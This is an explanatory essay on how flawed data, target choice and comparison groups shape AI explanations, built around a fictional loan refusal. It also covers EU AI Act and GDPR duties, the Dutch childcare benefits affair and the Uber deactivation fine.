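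The model relied heavily on that input, and SHAP correctly ranked it first of thirteen, with an average attribution of 1.384. After the researchers removed the copies, its attribution fell to 0.213 and its rank to fifth. They withdrew their finding that different things mattered in their two datasets, along with any advice on spacing out revision that was based on it. The original explanation described the model accurately but would have misled a teacher about the students.

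Poor data can also make explanations unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports simulations with ten inputs in two closely correlated groups of five, using 30 models each time. With complete data, the order of importance was unstable for 12 of the 20 pairs of inputs within the groups. With a tenth of the values missing, it was unstable for all 20. Imbalance had a similar effect in a second simulation, where the number of unstable pairs rose from 7 to 20 when one outcome was five times as common as the other. Loan records are usually unbalanced, since most people repay. The simulated data were strongly correlated, so the numbers won't carry over directly to a lender. But if a lender with correlated inputs retrains its model, its letters might then give different main reasons to people whose files haven't changed.

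The damage probably affects some groups more than others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that people from groups with few records get less reliable explanations, because methods that approximate a model around a single case have less data near those people's cases. It also reports that explanations become less accurate as a population changes, and that this happens faster for groups whose social and economic position is changing most.

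### When the model predicts the wrong thing

A model trained on accurate and complete records can still be built to predict the wrong quantity. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for an extra-care programme for people with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, which seemed a reasonable substitute for health needs because sick people generally cost more to treat.

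But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year. The researchers suggest causes such as difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. The algorithm treated these lower costs as lower need. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. The researchers estimate that removing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

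The usual checks would have missed this fault. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Feature attribution would not have revealed it either, because it divides the output among the inputs, and the target is not an input. An explanation of a Black patient's low score might have cited her few visits to specialists. That explanation would have been faithful to the algorithm, but a doctor could easily have taken the few visits as a sign of good health.

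To test the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models in the same way to predict different things.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Doctors could enrol patients below the automatic cut-off, but they corrected only a little of the bias. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. When the researchers and the manufacturer trained the algorithm to predict an index combining cost and health instead of future cost alone, the measured bias fell by 84%. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process.

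A lender must similarly choose what its model predicts. A model trained to predict profit could favour customers who often pay late fees, while one trained to predict repayment might not. An applicant needs to know what the score predicts to understand any reason the lender gives her, and she can't learn that from a list of inputs.

### The people she is compared with

An attribution also depends on data about the people in the comparison group. So far the lender has compared the refused applicant with all applicants. It could compare her with the people it approved, who earn €3,600 a month on average, have no unpaid debts and have been with their bank for ten years, or with only those who narrowly passed. The table again uses her original file, which still includes the debt.

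| | All applicants | Approved applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income, in hundreds of euros | 30 | 36 | 28 |
| Average unpaid debts | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Average years with the bank | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Average score | 520 | 610 | 500 |
| Points due to her income | −20 | −80 | 0 |
| Points due to her debt | −60 | −80 | −80 |
| Points due to her years with the bank | −10 | −20 | +10 |
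| Total gap | −90 | −180 | −70 |

Debt accounts for two-thirds of the gap in the first comparison, 44% in the second, where it ties with income, and more than 100% in the third. Her file, the formula and the decision are the same in all three comparisons. If the lender compared her with approved applicants and had room for only one reason in its letter, it could truthfully cite her income, and she might never learn about the debt that isn't hers.

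In simulated credit records, Sudjianto and Burakov found that the main reason for a low score could change with the comparison group. One declined applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her available credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the late payment was the largest reason for her lower score. Her borrowing became the largest reason when the comparison was with people who had passed despite payment histories more like hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the US rules on credit refusals accept more than one comparison group, including all applicants and people at or slightly above the passing score.

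Errors in other people's files can therefore change her explanation without changing her score. If wrongly matched debts have inflated the average from 0.15 to 0.25, correcting them would raise the part of the gap attributed to her debt from 60 points to 68, assuming the lender kept its formula.

*RelShap* (2026) argues that choosing between the training data and the full dataset as the comparison makes a negligible difference when the two have similar distributions. That seems right, but a lender can't assume similar distributions for approved applicants and all applicants, because the two groups differ by design. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tables of data rarely contain a neutral reference point, so a lender has to choose one. The practical remedy is to state the choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution to unstated assumptions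 and offers a checklist for reporting such choices.

The way a lender codes a field also affects the explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that simple steps such as turning an exact age into an age band can change how important age appears. An age of 30 may be unusual in a dataset where "under 50" is typical, and SHAP gives more credit to unusual values. Someone could therefore play down the role of age while preparing the data, without changing the explanation tool.

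### Finding bad data through explanations

Explanations can also help people find faults in data. In the best-known case, asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients because hospitals had given those with asthma intensive care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers discovered this pattern in the 1990s. Nobody could interpret the neural network trained on the data, but a less accurate system that learned written rules produced the rule that asthma lowers risk. The researchers inferred that the network had learned it too.

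They could have repaired the network, for example by removing asthma from its inputs, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia had also received extra care, in which case the network might have recommended sending them home.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can see how the predicted risk changes with age, for example. It was also slightly more accurate than the less readable methods they compared it with. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain that the earlier study had missed.

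The curve for heart rate revealed a different fault. It was flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that the data contained no heart rates in that range. The records gave 91% of patients a heart rate of 0, apparently because staff had entered 0 for anything normal or not measured.

A fault in a model is easier to find than to correct. A doctor can set the asthma effect to zero or redraw it by hand, but can't get the correct value from the records, because they contain few asthmatic patients who went without the extra care. Some patterns also remain unexplained, such as the jump in predicted risk at age 86. The researchers couldn't tell whether doctors treated people over 85 differently or the model produced the jump by accident.

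This kind of check works best when a pattern contradicts something the reader already knows. Any doctor would question the idea that asthma protects people, but few would question a model in which patients with fewer hospital visits need less care, so the bias in the health-cost algorithm could look sensible. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the general point that a faithful explanation shows scientists what a model relies on, but only other evidence can show whether the world works that way.

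Researchers test whether explanations can reveal faults in data by planting a fault. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to speech recordings so that a model would use them to recognise emotions. The explanations located the coughs well, with an average AUC of 0.92. AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But a model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance, so a highlighted cough doesn't prove that the training data were faulty. For models in general, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting misleading correlations a significant challenge.

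A language model can do some of the searching for flaws. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. In some copies, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk, much as asthma had. GPT-6 Astra, which could only run the models on inputs it chose, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. It also listed problems in 21 of 24 attempts on models with no planted flaw. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the effect existed but was small. In 15% of cases, they couldn't find the reported effect in the model.

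These results are encouraging for large faults of a known kind. The prompt named the three types of flaw to look for, and a short program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. Liu and Yang altered the models' outputs instead of the patient records, so the experiment doesn't show how often an audit would trace a strange pattern back to bad data. The language model also found 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models, but only 11% of them held among later patients, compared with 6% of relationships chosen at random.

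Checking an explanation's faithfulness can also reveal faults. Padi and colleagues tried to measure each skill's difficulty by the share of correct answers, excluding the answer they wanted to predict. If 60 of 100 answers are right, excluding a right answer gives 59/99, or 0.596, and excluding a wrong one gives 60/99, or 0.606. This small difference revealed the answer during training but was useless afterwards. The input received about 36% of the total attribution, and the model's AUC on new students fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. The researchers noticed the problem when they removed the supposedly most important inputs, retrained the model and got results that made no sense. A simpler screen, which tested each input alone against the answers, had exposed the duplicated rows.

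### What the lender has to write down

Nobody can check "one unpaid debt" without knowing where the entry came from and what it means. Paterakis and colleagues complain that most work on explainable AI covers only the model's outputs. They want explanations to include provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to them. For the debt, the lender would need to keep something like this:

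| Record | Entry for the debt | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | the bureau that sent it, the date, and the fact that it matched people by name only | whether the debt is hers |
| Meaning of the field | "unpaid" means 90 days overdue, including disputed bills | whether a disputed phone bill should count |
| Collection conditions | creditors report once a month, and small ones not at all | whether a debt she has paid could still appear |
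| Missing values | blank if the bureau doesn't reply, 0 only if it reports no debts | whether a 0 is a fact or a gap |
| Corrections | who changed the entry, when, and what it said before | whether the score used the old entry |
| Versions | the file, formula, threshold and comparison group used that day | whether the lender can reproduce the score and the letter |

The reasons for each rule need to be recorded too. *Code availability is not enough* (2026) gives an example from a US health survey, in which some answers about smoking are missing because the questions apply only to people who have quit. A rule that deleted every incomplete record would remove everyone who still smokes. Someone who read only the program would see that it keeps certain blanks, but would have to guess why. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) extends the record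 beyond the data to an auditable chain from the source through the decision to its effects.

The datasheet is the best-known format for documenting a whole dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2018, in *Datasheets for Datasets*, and modelled it on the sheets that come with electronic components. The people who create a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Hospitals would have learned from a good datasheet that a heart rate of 0 meant "normal or not measured". A datasheet would help the refused applicant less, because it describes the dataset and not her row. She might learn from it that the bureau matches people by name, but not that the bureau had matched her to the wrong person.

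ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning, is more concerned with measurement and management. Its parts cover terminology, quality measures, management requirements, working processes and governance. An organisation can use it to decide which qualities matter for a task, measure them and assign people to look after them. The measures can mislead, however. Completeness, for example, is roughly the share of required values that are present. If the bureau fails to reply for 100 of 10,000 applicants, the debt field is 99% complete. If the lender's program fills those gaps with zeros, the same calculation gives 100%, even though the data are now worse. The namesake's debt would also count as complete, recent and correctly formatted, and only a comparison with the real person would reveal the error.

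### What Article 10 covers

The standards are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act legally requires some of the same work for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems that score people's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, to manage the data used to train, validate and test it. A lender that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

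The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for their intended purpose. They must also suit the place and setting in which people will use the system. A provider must address questions such as where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what gaps remain, and whether they contain biases likely to lead to discrimination. It must also state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The provider of the health-cost algorithm would have had to write down that cost stood for need, and somebody might have challenged that assumption.

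Article 10 sensibly doesn't require perfect data, since no large dataset is free of errors. It also leaves much to the provider's judgement, because it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". The Act's list of technical documentation refers to datasheets describing the training data and their provenance. Providers prepare these documents for the authorities, so the refused applicant has no right under Article 10 to read them.

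Article 10 also doesn't cover the error in her case, because it applies to the data used to build and test the model, and the namesake's debt was in the file the lender used to make the decision. A separate provision requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative, but it doesn't mention the accuracy of individual entries. She would have to rely on data protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate.

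### Tracing an output to its training examples

Documentation describes a dataset in general. Another way to connect an output to its data is to identify the training examples that influenced it. For the lender's short formula, a programmer could delete one old loan, retrain the model, recalculate the applicant's score and repeat this for every loan, which would take a few thousand quick runs. For a large model, even one extra run may cost too much.

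Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang popularised a shortcut in their 2017 paper *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. It estimates how the model's error on case x would change if a training example z counted slightly more:

influence of z on x ≈ −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on one example, and ∇L measures how that error changes with each weight. H measures how the total training error curves around the final weights. If adjusting the weights to fit z better would also fit x better, the result is negative, which means that emphasizing z more in training would reduce the error on x.

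Tracing can reveal faults that other explanations miss. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an image model trained on pictures to which the researchers had added an artificial patch. When the model misclassified a picture of a sheep, a standard saliency map highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the real cause. A related method, which compares the loss gradients (∇L) of different pictures, identified training pictures of sheep with the patch as the most influential.

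For large language models, the results are much weaker. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights, using heavy approximations. They found that in larger models the influential passages tended to share an idea with the output, not just its wording. But the estimated influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Zhe Li and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested.

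A passage can also influence a model's statement without being what people would usually call its source. In a 2024 paper on tracing facts, Tyler Chang and colleagues searched a collection of 160 billion tokens, or pieces of words, for passages that had influenced a model's statements. The most influential passages often did not state the fact, and an older keyword-based search was better at finding passages that did.

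OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, performs the easier task of searching a model's complete training data, several trillion tokens, for exact matches to parts of the model's answer. It returns the matches within seconds. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the answer. The tool also needs access to all of the data, which most leading developers don't publish.

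Suppose the lender had used a language model to refuse the applicant. Even a perfect trace of the decision back to the model's training data would have missed the namesake's debt, because the lender supplied that information in the prompt. The bureau's note that it had matched the two women by name alone would have been far more useful.

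## Who answers for the decision, and what must they be able to show?

If the refused applicant complains that her file includes the other woman's debt, the lender can blame the credit bureau, and the bureau can reply that it didn't refuse the loan. An explanation that mentions the debt helps her find the mistake, but it doesn't establish who has to correct it.

### What accountability consists of

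In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can question and judge them. The forum might be a superior, a court, an ombudsman, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens was writing about European institutions, but his seven conditions for accountability also fit a lender.

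| Condition | In the loan case | What an explanation of the score adds |
|---|---|---|
| There is an actor and a forum | the lender, and an ombudsman or court | nothing |
| The actor is obliged to answer | a law or regulator requires a reply | nothing |
| The actor explains and justifies | why it refused her, and why that was reasonable | the cause, but no justification |
| The account concerns the actor's conduct | it bought data matched by name and set the threshold at 500 | only what the formula did |
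| The forum can ask questions | "How do you know the debt is hers?" | something to ask about |
| The forum can pass judgement | the refusal was wrong | some of the evidence |
| The actor may face consequences | a corrected decision, compensation or a fine | nothing |

"Your debt took away 80 points" describes a calculation. To justify the refusal, the lender would need repayment figures showing that one debt deserves such a large penalty, and a reason to trust records from a credit bureau that matches people by name alone. LIME and SHAP can't supply the figures or the reason, because these concern choices that people made outside the model.

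Bovens also argues that transparency is not the same as accountability, because publishing a formula doesn't make it anyone's job to examine it. Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible sanctions. Bovens thinks it does, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the broader word "consequences" because many ombudsmen can't punish anyone but still get people redress.

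### Checking the procedure without seeing the code

Lenders and tax offices often have reasons to keep a formula secret. Tax cheats who knew exactly what triggers an audit could avoid one. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in a 2017 law review article that an organisation can prove it followed its rules without publishing them. *Accountable algorithms* (2016), a blog post summarising their work, calls the property they want to prove "procedural regularity", which means that the organisation announced a rule in advance and applied it consistently in every case.

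Their method relies on two tools from cryptography. Before it makes any decisions, the lender publishes a commitment:

c = H(m, r)

Here m is the formula with its threshold, r is a long random number, and H is a function that turns any text into a short string of characters. Nobody can work out m from c, and the lender can't find a different formula that produces the same c. The random number stops a competitor from guessing likely formulas and testing each one against the published c.

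With each decision, the lender then issues a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that lets anyone verify that the committed formula gave this result for this applicant's file, without revealing the formula. If a dispute reaches court, a judge can order the lender to hand over m and r, then check that they produce c. The applicant would know that the lender hadn't invented a stricter threshold for her.

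But the proof would be just as valid if her file listed the wrong debt, because it shows only that the lender applied its formula correctly to the data in the file. Kim (2017) raises a related objection in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. The health-cost algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs could have passed a test of procedural regularity, since it applied the same rule to everyone. Researchers found its bias by comparing scores with patients' actual health, which is the kind of auditing Kim recommends.

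Kroll and colleagues present procedural regularity as a basis for investigating discrimination, not a substitute for it. The method is most useful against an organisation suspected of secretly treating people differently, but does little about a bad rule that everyone can see.

### When an explanation is the right tool

Explanations cost money, so *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) examines when society normally demands them from human decision-makers. It finds that society does so when a decision has affected someone other than the person who made it, there is some value in knowing whether it was mistaken, and there is some reason to suspect a mistake.

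The last condition is hard for the refused applicant to meet, because she needs the explanation to learn about the debt that would give her a strong reason to suspect a mistake. Doshi-Velez and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting a surprising outcome as grounds for suspicion. A woman who has never missed a payment might well be surprised by a refusal, but someone with less tidy finances might assume that the lender was right.

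Doshi-Velez and colleagues also compare explanation with two alternatives. A mathematical guarantee is best where people can state both the problem and the solution exactly, which is rare outside areas such as encryption. Statistical evidence works where people agree on what counts as a bad outcome and can tolerate waiting for enough of them to measure. Explanation suits decisions whose aims are hard to specify fully in advance, or whose inputs may be wrong. The loan refusal is such a decision, at least with regard to the false debt.

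| Tool | What it can establish | Would it catch the false debt? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | which facts mattered in one case | yes, if the applicant sees it and objects |
| Testing | how often the model is wrong on cases with known answers | unlikely, since one bad file barely changes an average |
| Audit | whether many decisions, or the procedures behind them, meet a standard | only if the auditors check the bureau's matching |
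| Logging | what the system received and produced, and when | no, but it shows where the debt came from |
| Independent review | whether this decision should stand | yes, if the reviewer can question the bureau |
| Cryptographic proof | that the lender applied its committed rule | no |

An auditor or reviewer who examines a decision months later can do very little without a log, although a log corrects nothing by itself.

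### A decision made by four companies

Suppose the lender now buys scores instead of building its own formula. A credit bureau supplies the debt data, a developer trains the model, a scoring company runs it and sells the results, and the lender applies its threshold. A loan officer can still overrule the outcome.

| Company | What it knows | What it must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | who reported the debt and how it matched the debt to her | the entry as sent, with its provenance and any correction |
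| Model developer | the training data, weights and test results | every version of the model, with the dates of use |
| Scoring company | the values it received and the score it returned | those values, the model version, and any adjustment after the model ran |
| Lender | her application, the threshold and what the officer did | the threshold that day, and any human change with its author and reason |

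Suppose the applicant was refused in March and complains in October. By then the developer has retrained the model, which now computes 210 + 10I − 60D + 5A, and the lender has lowered its threshold to 450. The lender runs her old file again and gets 210 + 280 − 60 + 30 = 460, enough to get the loan. The lender can't tell from this result whether someone made a mistake in March or the rules have changed since. If the scoring company kept the March version and the lender kept the March threshold, they can reproduce the score of 430 and the refusal, and then ask whether the debt was hers.

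The officer's part also needs a record. He might have received a score of 505 and refused her anyway. A log of only the score and the final decision would show that something happened in between, but not who did it or why. An explanation of the model would not explain why he refused her.

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis published in November by a privacy professionals' association, Jankov and Piernot (2026) argue that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect their software to an AI service commonly log the inputs and outputs, but often not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the thresholds or the later processing. The supplier of a hosted model may also update or replace it, so a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn. Jankov and Piernot report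 no survey, so "often" is their impression of the field. It is plausible, though, because each company mainly keeps the records it needs for its own business.

A lender can reduce the problem by contractually requiring suppliers to keep old versions and produce them on request. Courts can also place the duty on the company that holds the evidence. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), this applies when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A scoring company in that position can't simply refer the applicant back to the lender.

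### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act divides some of this work between the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. In the example, the lender is the deployer, and the scoring company is probably the provider if it sells the system under its own name.

The provider must design the system to record events automatically while it runs. It must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. The design must allow the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, resist the habit of deferring to it, and disregard or reverse an output. Companies that supply components must agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the provider.

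The lender must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months, though banks may have to keep them longer under financial rules. Six months is rather short, because an applicant refused in March might discover the false debt only when another lender refuses her the following winter.

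The Act also lists purposes for the logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring how the system works, but it sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their bodies or faces. It doesn't require a lender to log its threshold or the officer's reasons. A lender could therefore keep lawful logs and still be unable to reconstruct how it reached a refusal.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in uses such as credit scoring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

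### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2005 the Dutch tax administration paid parents an advance towards childcare and checked afterwards, sometimes five years later, whether they had been entitled to it. A computer system introduced in 2011 let the administration check far more applications. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a model trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications used several dozen indicators to select suspicious new ones. Officials then checked those by hand.

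One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of this indicator discriminatory. It later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for processing applicants' dual nationality, as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports.

Most of the financial damage came from what officials did after a check. If they found an error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, they reclaimed the whole year's allowance. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, mentions allowances of about €30,000 a year, which officials could reclaim for several past years. The largest allowances went to the parents with the lowest incomes. Parents whom officials suspected of malice or gross negligence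 couldn't get a personal repayment plan and had to repay in 24 equal monthly instalments, which is €1,250 a month for a single year's allowance of €30,000.

Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) reports that the tax authorities consistently refused to clarify their decisions, and that neither parents nor oversight bodies could get meaningful information about the model.

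A better explanation of the model would probably have exposed the use of nationality sooner, at least to a regulator. It would have done much less for a parent who had already received a demand for €30,000, because people, not the model, set the "all or nothing" rule behind it. In 2009 the government's legal adviser suggested reducing the allowance and assessing each case individually. The tax administration chose a harsher reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. The administration also applied the rule fairly consistently, so a cryptographic proof of regularity could have certified many of the unjust decisions.

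Not every case began with the model. An anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies, and officials stopped payments to whole groups of the agencies' customers. They assumed that 80% of these parents were in the wrong, but the inquiry found no data to support that figure. The inquiry's remit excluded the risk profiles that used nationality, so its report can't show how much of the harm began with a flag from the software.

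Explanations of the officials' own decisions might have prevented more. Between 2012 and 2019, the tax administration labelled about 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. The Venice Commission, citing the inquiry, reports that the label was unjustified in 94% of cases because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had not told the parents the grounds. The figure covers poor paperwork as well as false accusations, so it doesn't measure how many parents were innocent. Still, officials who have to write down their evidence and send it to the accused may notice when they have none.

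Even good explanations would have helped the parents only if someone had been willing to act on them. The parents could turn to several of what Bovens calls forums, but most of these failed. The tax administration handled objections slowly, and its reviewers were not independent of the official who had made the first decision. Some lower courts ruled for parents, but the highest administrative court overruled them. The Venice Commission adds that officials apparently left general instructions out of the case files they gave to the courts. In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 families, but the government didn't actively offer it.

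A later parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed the legislature, the executive and the judiciary. It warned that the underlying patterns remained and that more scandals could follow. Its recommendations include a right to personal contact with the government and easier access to legal aid, which might have got parents a hearing even though neither would explain an algorithm.

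The Venice Commission recommends that public bodies preserve anonymised training data when they introduce an AI system, so that investigators can look for bias later.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the same Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts without any human involvement, temporarily for suspected fraud and sometimes permanently for persistently low customer ratings. Drivers couldn't earn through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these automatic decisions, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

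Uber disputes this and has appealed. Sterling of Reuters reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) that Uber says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Uber also says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

A better explanation might have shortened some suspensions. Uber's systems flagged drivers for, among other things, taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare. A driver told which trip looked suspicious could reply that the road was closed. But his income would already have stopped, and the explanation would help only if somebody at Uber read his reply. If the problem was low ratings, he might understand the reason and still have no way to show that customers had rated him unfairly.

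The main violation was that software alone made the decisions to deactivate drivers. EU law generally forbids this for decisions with such serious effects, and *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, the CNIL, cites the "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. That finding would stand even if Uber had sent every driver a full and accurate explanation of the software's reasoning.

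Unlike the Dutch parents, the drivers eventually found a forum with power over Uber. More than 170 of them complained through a French human rights group in 2020, and the French regulator passed the case to its Dutch counterpart, which fined Uber six years after the complaint. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, compared with a legal maximum of 4%. PPC Land also cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the same law. The drivers get none of the fine, but a digital-rights group that helped them is preparing a compensation claim.

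Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said that a human being should have looked at Uber's decisions first. In the childcare affair, officials did check the flagged applications by hand, but they often treated small errors as fraud. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 on human intervention says that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when the case calls for it. That would help a driver whose detour had an innocent explanation, but it would have done little for a parent whose reviewer believed that one missing signature justified reclaiming a whole year's allowance.

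## What explanation does the law require?

The Dutch authority fined Uber under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Most of Europeans' right to an explanation also comes from the GDPR, although neither of the two articles it is based on uses the word "explanation".

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law permits them, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Article 15 lets people ask any organisation what personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes decisions of the kind described in Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the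 likely consequences.

The refused applicant might take "the logic involved" to mean the lender's reasons for refusing her, while the lender might take it to mean how its scoring works in general. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued for the general reading in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. If they were right, the lender could comply by telling every applicant that it scores income, debts and years with the bank. They pointed out that only recital 71 mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Recitals are introductory passages that help judges interpret a law but create no duties of their own. The European Parliament had wanted this explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out.

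Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest a decision. They also doubted that anyone can neatly separate an explanation of a system from an explanation of its decisions. They are plainly right about the lender's formula, because an applicant who has the formula and the threshold can work out why the lender refused her. Their point is weaker for a black box such as a neural network, because a general description of the network gives very little idea of what it will do with one person's file.

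### When a score counts as a decision

Even a generous reading of "the logic involved" helps only people subject to automated decisions, and credit bureaus long maintained that they made none. A German woman asked the credit bureau SCHUFA about her score after a lender turned her down. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

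The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21), ruling that a score is itself a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise only the lender would have a duty to explain the score, and it would not know how the bureau had produced it. The ruling also threatened the bureau's business. The law firm Heuking (2026) notes that such scoring is now generally forbidden unless one of the narrow exceptions in Article 22 applies.

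The court did not say how much influence is enough. Suppose the fictional lender's loan officer follows the score in 995 of every 1,000 cases. A judge would probably conclude that the score determines the decisions. If he instead studies each file and overrules the score in 150 cases, the decisions are arguably his, and the applicant may lose her claim under Article 15(1)(h). So a lender can weaken her right to an explanation by giving a person more say, even though that person may be no better at explaining the decision.

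### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused to give a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR by not providing meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't. That ruling was final, but the Vienna court that had to enforce it did not know exactly what the agency had to disclose, so it asked the CJEU. The CJEU's answer, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), is the most important ruling so far on explanations under the GDPR (case C-203/22).

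According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over just an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. If the fictional lender sent the applicant its scoring formula, it would therefore also have to tell her which facts on her file it used, which of them raised or lowered her score, and how many points she needed.

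The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which different data would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had helped propose this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, in 2017, soon after arguing that the GDPR contained no right to explanation. The court did not make counterfactuals compulsory, and a counterfactual alone might not satisfy the court, because it could mention the applicant's income but not their debt.

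The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal matter. A lender that describes a simpler procedure than the one it uses has not complied, even if the description is easy to understand. It is less clear whether an explanation from a tool such as LIME complies. LIME explains a decision using an imitation of the model rather than the procedure the lender applied, so a court would have to decide whether a close match is good enough.

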